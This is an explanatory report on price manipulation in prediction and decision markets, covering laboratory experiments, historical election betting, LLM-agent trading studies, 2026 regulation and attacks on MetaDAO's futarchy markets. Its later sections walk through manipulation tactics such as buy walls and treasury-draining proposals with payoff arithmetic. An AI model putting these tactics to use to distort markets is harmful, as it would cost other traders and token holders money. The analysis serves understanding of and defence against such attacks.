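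The second experiment put 186 people into pairs, so that a partner could undo a lie and leave the liar with a loss. Average errors were 0.6 points lower when the computer followed the prices than when it flipped a coin, but the standard error was 5 points. The true effect could easily have been an increase of 6 points, as in the first experiment, so the data are too noisy to support Teschner and colleagues' conclusion that a second trader had eliminated manipulation.

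They also thought ordinary traders were unlikely to learn the trick, and admitted that they had been tempted to trade honestly during test runs even though they knew how to profit from lying. But the sessions lasted only about 17 minutes. They mention the American Civics Exchange, a market on political outcomes that awarded monthly prizes based on prices at a fixed deadline. Within the first month, traders were pushing prices just before the deadline, and the exchange switched to random closing times.

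### Correct prices that managers ignore

Even an accurate price is useless if the decision maker does not believe it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, each with eight traders and four managers, for a total of 196 markets. One of three states, X, Y or Z, was true. Traders bought and sold three securities, each of which paid 10 in one state and nothing in the others. The managers saw the prices of all trades and then voted on a policy. They gained 400 if they adopted the policy that fitted the true state and lost 400 if they adopted either of the others. They could also keep the status quo, which paid 100. A manager should therefore vote for a policy only when

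400p − 400(1 − p) > 100, which means p > 62.5%.

Suppose the true state is Y. Four traders know that the state is not X, and the other four know that it is not Z. If all trade honestly, eight people are willing to buy Y and only four are willing to buy each of X and Z, so the price of Y rises above the others and everyone learns the true state. In about half the markets, two of the traders who had ruled out X earned 1,000 if the managers adopted the policy for X, and lost 400 if they adopted the policy for Y or Z. These two manipulators would bid for X instead of Y, leaving six buyers for each. By this reasoning, manipulators can hide the true state but cannot push the price of a false one above it.

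In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether manipulators were present. In the other half, managers and honest traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present. The last two columns of the table show what a manager would earn on average if that manager's vote alone decided the policy. The first is for a manager who always votes for the state with the highest price, and the second is for the votes managers actually cast.

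| Market | Highest price was right | Votes that followed it | Right policy adopted | Payoff from following prices | Payoff from actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knows | 93% | 89% | 93% | 343 | 312 |
| No manipulators, but people suspect them | 95% | 76% | 76% | 374 | 237 |
| Manipulators, and everyone knows | 75% | 59% | 59% | about 200 | 78 |
| Manipulators, and people only suspect them | 68% | 58% | 43% | about 143 | 78 |

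The second row shows the harm from distrust alone. Prices were as good a guide as in the first row, but suspicious managers gave up 137 of the 374 they could have earned. In the third row, worse prices reduced the payoff from following them by 143 compared with the first row, and the managers' own choices reduced their earnings by a further 122. They would have earned more by keeping the status quo every time and taking the 100.

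Caution doesn't explain this, because when managers knew that manipulators were present, 11% of their votes went to the status quo, while 30% went to a policy other than the one with the highest price. They were trying to outguess the manipulators, and usually failed. A large gap between prices was still good evidence of which policy was right. When the highest price was at least four times the next, the policy with that price was the right one in 14 of 15 markets with known manipulators and in 11 of 13 with suspected ones.

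Managers who were unsure whether manipulators were present could have earned an average of 242 across markets with and without them by always voting for the policy with the highest price. They had some ability to tell the two kinds of market apart, since they followed prices less often when manipulators were present. The evidence on the effect of suspicion alone comes from seven sessions of each kind and is only moderately strong. The drop in right policies from 93% to 76% narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, while the rise in votes for the status quo just meets it.

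Choo and colleagues suggest restricting who may trade and telling decision makers about the restriction, which might reduce both kinds of harm. They also suggest showing managers how well similar markets have done. If a decision market's rules oblige the board to follow the prices, distrust cannot change the decision in this way. But under such a rule, the managers would also have had to follow the highest price in the 25% or 32% of manipulated markets where it was wrong.

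### Why the experiments disagree

The 2006 traders knew which way the manipulators would push prices, whereas Deck and colleagues' traders did not know whether one was active. This must explain part of the difference between the two results, but Choo and colleagues' experiment suggests that it is not the main part. Announcing that manipulators were present, without saying which security they would buy, raised the share of markets that priced the correct state highest only from 68% to 75%.

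The manipulators' incentives probably matter more. Hanson and Oprea's theory assumes that these incentives are unrelated to the asset's true value, as they are when manipulators earn a bonus for a high price or for a target drawn at random. In the experiments where manipulation did serious harm, the manipulators profited only if people came to believe something the manipulators knew was false. A builder who wants the contract whether or not the factory is a good idea resembles the 2006 manipulators, while a contractor who knows that its bridge will collapse and needs the city to think otherwise resembles the later ones.

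*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market in which one very rich trader overvalues a candidate. The trader's error distorts the price in proportion to its size multiplied by the trader's share of all the capital. The distortion fades as other traders learn, but it lasts longer if they learn slowly or copy the market price. The traders in this model are simple equations, and the rich trader is mistaken rather than dishonest, but a manipulator who placed the same bets would have the same effect.

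The third of the capital that Deck and colleagues' manipulators held is therefore a large share. But Choo and colleagues' two manipulators together held only a quarter and paid for their own losses. Each stood to gain 1,400 from getting the policy they wanted instead of the right one, and their cash and securities were worth only 250, so they could lose everything they traded with and still come out ahead if they got their policy. The stake in a government contract can easily be even larger relative to the money in a small market.

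The result also depends on whether the experimenter measures price errors or wrong choices. In Teschner and colleagues' first experiment, lying raised price errors by about a sixth but caused only a few more wrong choices per hundred, because a price error affects the choice only when it changes which price is higher. By contrast, in Choo and colleagues' markets where manipulation was suspected but absent, the prices were in the right order and the managers still chose badly.

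None of these experiments combined cancelled bets with traders who had a stake in the chosen action, although decision markets normally cancel some bets and often have such traders. Teschner and colleagues mention a 2013 experiment by Henner Gimpel and Florian Teschner that did combine them and found manipulation.

### Markets with AI traders

Some recent experiments use language models as traders, which makes it cheap to run thousands of markets. The models are poor substitutes for people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that they generally keep prices close to an asset's true value and produce weaker bubbles than human traders do. But AI agents increasingly trade in real markets too. In May 2026, the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could let their own AI agents trade for them.

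In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran 1,772 markets in which three AI traders each had part of the answer to a yes-or-no question. To imitate manipulation, Galanis opened the markets at 30%, 50% or 70%. The opening price had no detectable effect on average, but it did matter in the hardest puzzles, where traders had to reason several steps about what the others knew. The typical market in those puzzles ended at an uninformative 50%. Newer models tested in April 2026 did better on the easier puzzles but not on the hardest. A false price seems to last when traders cannot work out the right one. People may be slower than AI traders to correct a false price, since Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, could still detect the effect of random price shocks after 60 days in markets with human traders.

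A shifted opening price is a mild test, because no trader tries to keep it there. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) instead instructs some traders, all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, to work out the true answer and bet against it. In one version, software skips these traders' bets once the price of the true answer has passed 65%, which saves their money for markets that are still undecided. They have the same aim as Deck and colleagues' manipulators, but nobody tells them the answer, so when the model gets the question wrong, its bet pushes the price towards the truth.

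## Price manipulation in political betting, from the 1880s to 2026

People who bet on elections often want one side to win, and some also want the odds to look good for that side, because a campaign that seems to be winning may find it easier to raise money, keep its volunteers working and persuade supporters to vote. Election markets therefore attract people with real stakes and far more money than a laboratory experiment can give its participants. But nobody knows what the correct price was on a given day, so researchers have to judge an attempt at manipulation by how the price moved afterwards. Often they can't be sure that anyone was trying to manipulate it.

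### A century of accusations

Between 1880 and 1944, New York had a large, open market in election bets. Betting peaked in 1916 at the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent, according to Rhode and Strumpf's *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006). Newspapers printed the odds almost daily, and around 1900 they also printed the names of many bettors, so a large bet could serve as an advertisement. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a fund for such bets, and so did Republicans on Wall Street. In 1916 Democrats complained that their opponents were using bets to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds and influence upstate farmers, who read about the betting in the papers.

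Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 prices from newspapers and found 46 accusations of manipulation. Twenty-seven concerned fake bets between friends, or offers that the bettor withdrew as soon as somebody accepted, and these had little effect on the odds. The other 19 alleged that people had bet real money to move the price. When newspapers accused Republicans of doing this in a presidential race, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 points on the day of the alleged attack and recovered the next day. When newspapers accused Democrats, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points over two days and then dropped back sharply.

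Local races may have been easier to influence. When Rhode and Strumpf added elections for governor and mayor to their analysis, the price was still above its earlier range five days after an alleged Democratic attack. About half of the alleged attacks came in the last four days of the campaign, so a five-day distortion could last until the vote. But an accusation doesn't prove manipulation, and real news may have caused some of these movements. Overall, the odds were a good guide, with about four-fifths of prices, excluding even-money bets, correctly indicating whether the candidate would win the popular vote.

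On 15 October 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes on TradeSports, an online exchange. TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's trades had caused the fall. Rhode and Strumpf found that the effect was indistinguishable from ordinary price movements three minutes after the selling stopped. The investor would have lost more than 10% by buying the contracts back at once. An attack on 13 September had lowered the price by 13 points over 14 minutes, and its effect took about 45 minutes to fade.

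Neither attack changed the odds for long, but the October attack used only about $20,000 and was covered in *The Wall Street Journal* and *Time*. A full-page advertisement in the *Journal* would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf conclude that the attack succeeded if the investor wanted publicity.

One of them had also tried to manipulate a market himself. In 2000 he made eleven bets totaling $3,116 on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange that limited each trader to $500. This was about 2% of all trading in that year's presidential markets. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back, so the bets contained no information about the election. On average, they raised the price of the chosen contract by 4% within half an hour. Half of the rise was gone after two hours and all of it after twelve.

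The exchange ran two markets on the election, one on who would get the most votes and one on each party's share of the vote. Real news should have moved both. When the experimenter bet in only one market, the other barely moved, which suggests that traders didn't treat the bet as news. When he bet in both, as someone with inside information might, the effect lasted about a day. With only eleven bets, though, ordinary price movements could easily have hidden a small effect that lasted longer.

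### Seven million dollars on Romney

The largest market on the 2012 presidential election was on Intrade, an Irish exchange. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) obtained a record of every trade, with account numbers but no names, for *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. One trader bet steadily on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama, and lost $6.9 million when Obama won. The trader supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over two years, and a third of the money bet on him in the last two weeks.

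On the afternoon of election day, Intrade had standing orders to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30% of the $10 each would pay if he won, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71%. One trader had placed most of these orders. To push Romney's price below 28% or Obama's above 71%, other traders first had to fill all the standing orders for that candidate. At 7:30 that evening, filling the Obama orders would have cost over $100,000, and nobody could deposit new money with Intrade that quickly.

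The trader spent more than $375,000 over the next 90 minutes to hold the price on Intrade, while Obama's price rose on Betfair, a British exchange. The trader withdrew at about nine o'clock, as the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting. Intrade's price for Obama then quickly rose to Betfair's level.

Rothschild and Sethi considered whether the trader simply believed Romney would win. At these prices, the trader would have made roughly $13 million if Romney had won, so the bets made sense for anyone who thought his chance was well above a third. Stubborn belief was also common, since 87% of Intrade's traders never switched sides. But Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair, so someone who only wanted to bet on him should have bought them there. Betfair was harder and more expensive to use, though, especially for Americans.

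The trader may instead have been insuring other investments. Someone who had bet on falling share prices might want a payment if Romney won, because in 2004 investors had expected a Republican victory to raise share prices. But such insurance would not have worked in 2012, because share prices fell slightly during the first debate, when Romney's chances improved, and rose slightly when Obama won.

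The remaining explanation is that the trader wanted to make Romney's campaign look stronger than it was. The $6.9 million was small compared with the $2.6 billion spent on the election. The timing also fits, because the trader stopped defending the price once the last swing state had voted. But the trader returned about an hour later to support Romney at a much lower price, which is hard to explain as an effort to influence voters. Rothschild and Sethi consider manipulation likely but cannot prove it.

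They also doubt that it achieved any political aim. By mid-afternoon on election day, people had noticed the strange orders and posted pictures of them online, and anyone could compare Intrade's odds with Betfair's.

### A suspected manipulator who won

In October 2024, people had the same suspicion about Polymarket, an exchange that uses cryptocurrency, after a few accounts bet about $30 million on Donald Trump and his odds improved. The most active account, Fredi9999, had $13.8 million on Trump to win the election, according to Fortune (2024). A French trader who called himself Théo said he was behind the bets. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that his intent was "just making money" and that he had "absolutely no political agenda".

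Trump won. The analysis firm Chainalysis traced nine accounts to Théo, with a combined profit of nearly $79 million, The Block reported. The Daily Beast's *How One Polymarket Gambler’s Big Bet on Trump Paid Off* put the profit at up to $85 million, in a market with more than $3.6 billion of trading.

The outcome of one bet is weak evidence about why somebody placed it. Suppose manipulators' candidates win 50% of the time, well-informed bettors' candidates win 70% of the time, and Théo was at first equally likely to be either kind of bettor. Trump's victory then raises the chance that Théo was well informed from 50% to only 58%. Likewise, the 2012 trader's loss does little to show that the trader was a manipulator.

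Théo's preparation is better evidence that he wasn't trying to manipulate the price. He had noticed that Trump did better in polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote, and he paid for a private poll to check, which a manipulator would have had little reason to do.

The episode also shows that correcting a price that looks manipulated is risky. The usual defence of prediction markets relies on traders betting against such prices, but those who bet against Théo and held their bets to the end lost their money. If large bets sometimes come from people who know more, cautious traders will leave some false prices uncorrected.

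### Random pushes in 817 markets

Nobody can say where the price would have gone without the large trader in any of these cases. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi describe an experiment designed to measure a trader's effect on the price. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 markets on Manifold, on subjects from elections and wars to the Oscars. For each market, they chose at random whether to buy enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points, buy enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points, or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

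News would still move individual prices, but it should affect the three groups equally on average, so a lasting gap between the raised and lowered markets must come from the bets. The gap started at 10 points and closed slowly.

| Time since the bets | Remaining gap | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

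Of the markets, 46 had already resolved by day 60, and the bets had no detectable effect on their final prices. In the other 771, a gap of 5.9 points remained. The later estimates are less precise, and the overall gap after 60 days could plausibly have been anywhere from about 3 to 8 points, but other traders had clearly not removed the whole effect.

Moving the prices was also cheap. A dollar bought 100 units of Manifold's play money, and users could donate their winnings to charity at the same rate. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where moving the price 5 points would have cost more than 200 units, or $2.

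Their model shows why a price may not fully recover even if the push fools nobody. Manifold's automated market maker holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares. In the simplest version, it prices a "yes" share at n/(n + y) and keeps the product of n and y constant as people trade. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. If somebody spends about 106 units on "yes" shares, the market maker ends up with about 1,106 "no" shares and 904 "yes" shares, and the price rises to 55%.

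In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation, eleven traders each have 100 units, and their estimates of the event's probability are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. After the manipulator pushes the price up, pessimists bet more heavily against the event and optimists hold fewer "yes" shares, which lowers the price. But because the traders dislike risk and have limited money, and the manipulator never sells, the price settles after losing only about 40% of the increase.

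The price recovers further if there are more traders, who have more money between them, or if the traders agreed about the right price beforehand. It recovers less if they take the market price as evidence and revise their beliefs towards it, and not at all if they adopt the market price as their belief.

The experiment broadly fits these predictions. This table compares how much of the push different kinds of market had undone after a week.

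| Feature of the market | Markets with it | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the day before the bet | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| Above-average number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Above-average number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| Above-average trading since the market opened | 31% | 19% |

"Above-average" here means at or above the median. Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't choose at random which markets had many traders, so other features of those markets may explain their faster recovery. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, other people had undone only 37% of the push after a week.

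These markets were small. Before the experiment, they averaged 27 participants and about $19 in total trading, with about 25 cents traded on the previous day. A false price can easily last for weeks when hardly anyone is trading.

To check whether play money was the reason, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They pushed prices up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $16 and never more than $175. The raised prices stayed above the lowered ones on all six days with complete data, although the gap was narrowing. Among markets with recent trading, prices had reversed 43% of the push in the cash markets and 51% in the play-money ones. The cash sample was too small for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that cash made the markets much harder to manipulate.

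These results seem to contradict Rhode and Strumpf, who saw prices recover within hours or minutes. The size of the push probably explains part of the difference. Traders could see at once that something was wrong when Bush's price fell to 10 with no news to explain it, but a move from 40 to 45 on an obscure question looks ordinary. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that very small pushes change little and very large ones aren't believable, so a medium-sized push may have the greatest lasting effect. Presidential markets also have frequent polls and many people watching, which may help their prices recover.

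Nobody has repeated the experiment in a market as large as Polymarket's on the 2024 election. More traders would be watching, but reversing a price change of the same size would cost them much more, and they might take a very expensive bet as a sign that the bettor knows something. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger of manipulation, because they bet only once in each market and a real manipulator could keep buying.

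### Large traders and the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first major American elections since prediction markets became mainstream. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reported that bettors had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and that the two main exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, had partnerships with prominent news organisations. Kalshi said other buyers cancel out attempts to manipulate its odds. Two months after a small push to prices on Manifold, other traders had reversed less than half of the change, although Kalshi's main election markets are far larger.

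The defence depends on who the other buyers are. In Kalshi's election markets, people who have made more than 5,000 trades are 0.2% of users but account for 78.7% of the money traded, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). They had the best returns, and their trading showed no partisan pattern. As a group, people who made only one trade lost 56% of their money. This is encouraging because it suggests that profit-seeking traders set the price and earn money from those who bet on the side they like.

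Polymarket is just as concentrated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyzed more than a billion transactions and found that the top 1% of wallets, the accounts that hold users' cryptocurrency, are responsible for 79.2% of the money in its markets. It cautions that one person may own several wallets, and that buying an election contract does not reveal the buyer's politics or motive. When a few traders have most of the money, prices are accurate if those traders want only profit, but a single rich partisan can have a large influence, as the Romney trader did. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for accurate prediction markets comes from exchanges that strictly limit each trader's bets. The Iowa exchange, with its $500 limit, was one of them.

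Spreading false information may be a cheaper way to move a price than trading, because it doesn't require buying contracts at a bad price. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) describes a stunt with fake polls before the midterms. The stunt may not have been meant to influence the betting sites, but it came amid growing concern about such attempts.

Misleading odds can also do harm after an election. In June 2026 the markets favoured Spencer Pratt, a Republican, to get through the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. When he lost, right-wing influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud, and some of their posts were labelled as paid partnerships. Kalshi later told its paid partners not to question official vote counts. If people treat odds this way, a candidate who expects to lose has a reason to push up their own odds even if doing so won't persuade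 any voters.

### Rules against pushing a price

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the main American regulator of these exchanges. Section 6(c) of the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibit manipulation and fraud. But *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) explains that no statute defines manipulation, and that courts have struggled for decades to distinguish it from aggressive but legitimate trading. The trades of 2012 and 2024 are hard to classify for this reason. In both cases somebody bet millions on one candidate, and nobody can tell why from the trading records alone.

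Macey and Enriques see little need to ban trades that merely push a price, since they expect other traders to correct the price at the manipulator's expense. They cite evidence that pushing a price rarely works, including Rhode and Strumpf's research and a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson and colleagues. In that experiment, everyone could work out which way the manipulators would push. Macey and Enriques would treat false statements as ordinary fraud, and have exchanges and the CFTC refuse to list contracts whose outcome traders can influence.

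The argument works best against people who hope to profit from the trades themselves. A partisan may regard the loss as a campaign expense, and the publicity from the $20,000 attack in 2004 would have been good value even if the attacker had lost the whole sum. A manipulator's loss also doesn't guarantee that the price recovers in time. Rasooly and Rozzi's bets gave other traders a chance to profit, but those traders left much of it unused for two months.

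Prosecutors have so far concentrated on inside information. In April 2026 they brought the first American criminal case for insider trading in a prediction market, accusing a soldier of using classified information to bet on a covert operation. A month later they charged a Google engineer over bets on the company's unpublished search rankings. European regulators have focused on the same problem. Hanke and Koppl (2026) report in *Big Players ravage prediction markets* that the European Securities and Markets Authority called prediction markets "rife with insider trading" in September.

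Tougher rules may come from the American states. Michigan Public (2026) called the federal approach light-touch and reported that dozens of states had gone to court to have prediction market sites regulated as gambling businesses. By September, states were trying to outlaw the sites as unlicensed casinos, according to AP's *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026). Such bans would reduce manipulation by closing the markets to everyone, including honest traders.

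### When the price makes the decision

Someone who manipulates election odds gets publicity and perhaps some donations or votes, but the odds rarely decide anything. In a decision market, moving a price by a few points can get the manipulator's preferred action chosen. The builder in the factory example would earn 400,000 if the builder's preferred option had the higher price when the decision was made.

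If a board compares average prices over a week, the length of a distortion matters more than its size. An attack like the one in October 2004, with a 44-point fall lasting three minutes, would lower the weekly average by about a hundredth of a point. A 5-point push that faded as slowly as those on Manifold would change the average by at least 3.7 points, enough to reverse a close decision.

Manipulators in election markets also risk losing the money they bet. The Romney trader lost $6.9 million because every contract settled. In a decision market, a trader who pushes down the price of an action that is then rejected gets the money back.

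A company's market on its own second factory would also have fewer outside checks, because no other exchange is likely to have a price for it. People could see that Intrade's odds were strange because Betfair offered the same bet, and Manifold markets recovered about twice as much in a week when Metaculus had the same question.

New York's experience is more hopeful. Its odds remained a good guide to election results for decades while both parties bet heavily, perhaps partly because they were betting against each other. A decision with rich supporters and rich opponents might be balanced in the same way. But many decisions are more like the factory, where one builder gains a lot and thousands of shareholders each lose a little. Few of those shareholders would have a reason to spend money defending the price unless they expected to profit from the trades themselves.

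## MetaDAO: organisations that let token prices approve their spending

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money and its rules in software on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Most DAOs resemble public companies, as Fortune (2026) explains. Members vote on proposals, and those who own more tokens have more voting power. MetaDAO, which launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, replaced votes with decision markets in its own token, META. It also runs decision markets for other organisations, including new ventures that raised their first money through it. The prices determine whether a proposal passes, anyone can trade, and the person who submits a proposal often gets the money if it passes.

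### One proposal from start to finish

In early 2025 MetaDAO's traders decided whether to hire Robin Hanson, who invented futarchy, as an adviser. They pushed the price of META higher in the market that assumed he was hired than in the one that assumed he wasn't, so MetaDAO hired him. CoinDesk (2025) put his fee at 20.9 META over two years, then worth $24,000, which gave him a small stake in the best-known organisation using futarchy.

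*MetaDAO*, a technical guide, describes how the software opens a pass market and a fail market for each proposal and splits dollars and META into conditional tickets like those in the factory example. A trader who deposits 1,200 digital dollars receives 1,200 pass-dollars and 1,200 fail-dollars. If she swaps the pass-dollars for one pass-META, she ends up with a real META if the proposal passes and gets her $1,200 back if it fails.

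Trading normally lasts three days. The software then compares the average price in each market, and the proposal passes if the pass average is higher by a set margin, which Bankless gave as 3% in October 2025. Each organisation can choose its own margin and trading period, according to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*. If a proposal passes, the software can make the payment itself.

Averaging makes late manipulation expensive. To raise a three-day average by 3% in the last six hours, a manipulator would have to hold the price 36% above where it would otherwise be. The software also limits how fast the recorded price can move. But the first day counts as much as the last, as Delphi Digital points out, so prices from before most people have read the proposal still affect the result.

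### Buying tokens at a discount

In the winter of 2023–24, the trader Ben Hawkins proposed that MetaDAO sell him $50,000 worth of META below the market price. According to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, he then spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal passed, but it failed. Proph3t, MetaDAO's pseudonymous co-founder, said that Hawkins used much of the money to bid for pass-META at about twice the going price. Other traders sold to him because they doubted that META would double in value if he got his discount, and they expected to buy back more cheaply later.

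The episode is a popular example of a manipulator losing to better-informed traders, but "spent" is misleading. When the proposal failed, the software cancelled the trades in the pass market, so Hawkins got back whatever he had bid there. The traders who sold to him got their META back and made nothing. Selling was still attractive because they stood to gain a lot if the proposal passed and lose nothing if it failed.

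Hawkins's next offer was harder to abuse, because a buyer who pushed up the pass price to win approval would also raise the price he had to pay. In *Proposal 8*, written with 0xNallok, Hawkins proposed to pay $100,000 for META at the average pass price or $200 a token, whichever was higher. At META's price of $695.92 on 18 February 2024, he would have received about 144 tokens.

Around the same time, the investment firm Pantera offered to buy META tokens at $100 each. The publicity helped push the price above $1,000, and MetaDAO rejected the offer, according to Delphi Digital's *MetaDAO Initiates Dutch Auction*.

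A proposal for a much larger discounted sale failed on 13 October 2025. Two investment firms, DBA and Variant, each wanted to buy $3 million of new META at $4.08 a token, about 30–40% below the market price, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. META prices by then were not comparable with earlier ones because there were roughly 20 million tokens instead of 14,530. Traders exchanged about $879,000 in the proposal's markets. META rose more than 16% to $6.95 when the proposal failed, although enthusiasm about a recent token launch on MetaDAO also contributed.

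Suppose 19.6 million tokens were trading at $6, making MetaDAO worth $117.6 million. Adding 1.47 million tokens and $6 million in cash would lower the value of each token by 2.2%, to about $5.87. The investors would gain $2.6 million at the other holders' expense. To clear a 3% margin, the deal would have had to add another $6.6 million in value, perhaps through the firms' advice or reputation.

DBA's co-founder, Jon Charbonneau, conceded afterwards that the discount was too large and that asking a market to approve fixed terms was a mistake. Later that month the market approved a different plan, which let MetaDAO sell up to 2 million META privately if it disclosed each sale within 24 hours. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* says this raised $10 million, which is at least $5 a token. Holders got a better price but had to trust the people negotiating it.

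### A raid on Umbra's treasury

On 31 July 2026 somebody proposed that Umbra, a privacy project that uses MetaDAO's markets, send $1.57 million, almost all its money, to the proposer's own account. Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* describes what followed. The attacker made a series of small purchases to raise the pass price, then sold $103,600 worth of tokens in the fail market, pushing the price there down to $0.26. Another trader sold $86,000 worth of pass tokens. In the next eight minutes, 67 more trades brought the pass price back below the fail price. The attacker soon stopped, and the proposal failed with the pass price 17% below the fail price.

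Blockworks Research concludes that traders profit from correcting an attack, and that they earn more as the attacker spends more. This is true of the fail market, where the trades stood. Anyone who bought tokens there at $0.26 made money if they were worth more, and the attacker lost the difference. But the people who sold overpriced pass tokens earned nothing from those sales, which did much to save the treasury, because the software cancelled them.

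The attacker also gave up after committing about $135,000, less than a tenth of the prize. Someone with more money would have had good reason to continue. And the proposal was so obviously bad that every trader knew which way to bet.

The defence still worked better than an ordinary vote had a month earlier at another organisation, BonkDAO. An attacker bought about $4.4 million worth of its token, BONK, enough to meet the 1% turnout requirement. Hardly anyone else voted, and the attacker passed their own proposal and took an estimated $20 million.

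### Owners who want the cash

Insiders openly backed a proposal in June 2026, and it passed. The founder of Zinc, a Solana trading and gaming business, had raised about $969,000 through MetaDAO for a privacy tool, then built Zinc instead. Investors in the first project held a token called ZKFG, while Zinc had since issued its own. A group with about 65% of the ZKFG in circulation joined the founder in proposing to buy out all ZKFG holders at 15 cents a token. Solana Compass reports that the pass price closed at 16.14 cents, 4.5% above the fail price of 15.45 cents.

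It is odd that anyone would pay 16.14 cents for a token that the buyout would redeem for 15. Some traders may have expected the buyout to lapse because the buyers would not put up the money within the required seven days. Or somebody may have been paying extra to get the proposal passed. Buying every token that the group did not already own at 16.14 cents would have cost only about $12,000 to $16,000 more than the tokens' redemption value. The closing prices are consistent with either explanation.

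They also don't show that 15 cents was a fair offer. The buyout would cost at most $585,000. According to Solana Compass, Zinc was paying 1% of its revenue into the ZKFG treasury, which at that month's pace would come to about $578,000 a year. But traders were comparing the offer with what ZKFG would be worth if the buyout was rejected, and that value depended heavily on a founder who wanted the buyout to go through.

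Three months earlier, token holders had forced Ranger Finance to give back its money despite opposition. The company had raised funds by selling a token, RNGR, through MetaDAO. SolanaFloor's *$RNGR Buyback Proposal Sparks Debate on Ownership Coins* reported that within three days of the sale, some investors proposed that the company spend $2 million buying RNGR. Critics suspected these investors of wanting a buyer for their own tokens. In March 2026 holders accused Ranger of having misstated its 2025 revenue and proposed liquidating its treasury. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and SolanaFloor reported that $5.04 million was withdrawn for distribution to holders. When Ranger later closed, its management partly blamed the liquidation, according to SolanaFloor (2026).

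Supporters said the market had protected investors from a team that failed to deliver. Opponents said it had let poorly informed traders wreck a business. Both could be right, because the market measured only which option traders expected to make the token worth more. If a token trades at 80 cents for every dollar the organisation holds in cash, handing out the cash raises its value by 25%, whatever happens to the staff or customers.

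Using the token's price as the objective is practical because a pass token turns into an ordinary token, so nobody has to calculate an official result. But a token's price can rise for reasons unrelated to how well the organisation is doing. In July 2026 META gained 58% in a month, although MetaDAO's revenue had fallen by nearly 80% from one quarter to the next. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* attributes the rise more to new exchange listings than to income. A proposal that attracts attention may therefore pass even if it does little for the business.

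### Three ways to pass a bad proposal

The Umbra attacker tried to take everything at once. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, the source of the earlier example about a badly timed marketing campaign, describes subtler attacks. Its examples assume that the fail token trades at $1.00 and that a proposal passes only if the pass token trades at least 2% higher.

In the first, someone asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership with a wallet company. The work would cost the proposer $180,000 and would be worth more to the organisation than the fee. The proposer places a buy wall, a standing order to buy pass tokens at $1.02, so the price cannot fall below that level until other traders have filled the order. If the proposer takes the money and does nothing, the tokens will be worth $0.99, so the proposer will lose three cents on each one bought at $1.02.

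If sceptics sell 4 million tokens into the wall, a proposer who skips the work loses $120,000 on those tokens. Doing the work would cost $180,000, so the proposer skips it and keeps $180,000 of the fee instead of $120,000. If sceptics sell 10 million tokens, skipping the work would cost $300,000, so the proposer does it, and the tokens are then worth what the proposer paid for them. The organisation therefore gets honest work only if sceptics bet against it by selling more than 6 million tokens. A lawsuit would not help if the proposal's terms let the proposer decide whether to deliver.

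The proposer would need about $4.1 million to buy 4 million tokens, which is a lot to tie up for an extra $60,000. But many of these markets have few traders. Trading in the Umbra markets totalled only about $358,000. If sceptics sold 100,000 tokens into the wall, defending it would cost $3,000.

The second attack simply transfers money to the proposer, who asks for $1 million for consulting that the organisation doesn't need. The payment would reduce the token's value to $0.98, so the proposer loses four cents on each token bought to hold the pass price at $1.02. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 on them but still comes out $600,000 ahead. The attack loses money only if they sell more than 25 million. If the payment accounts for the whole 2% fall in value, there are 50 million tokens, so traders would have to sell half of them to make the attack unprofitable.

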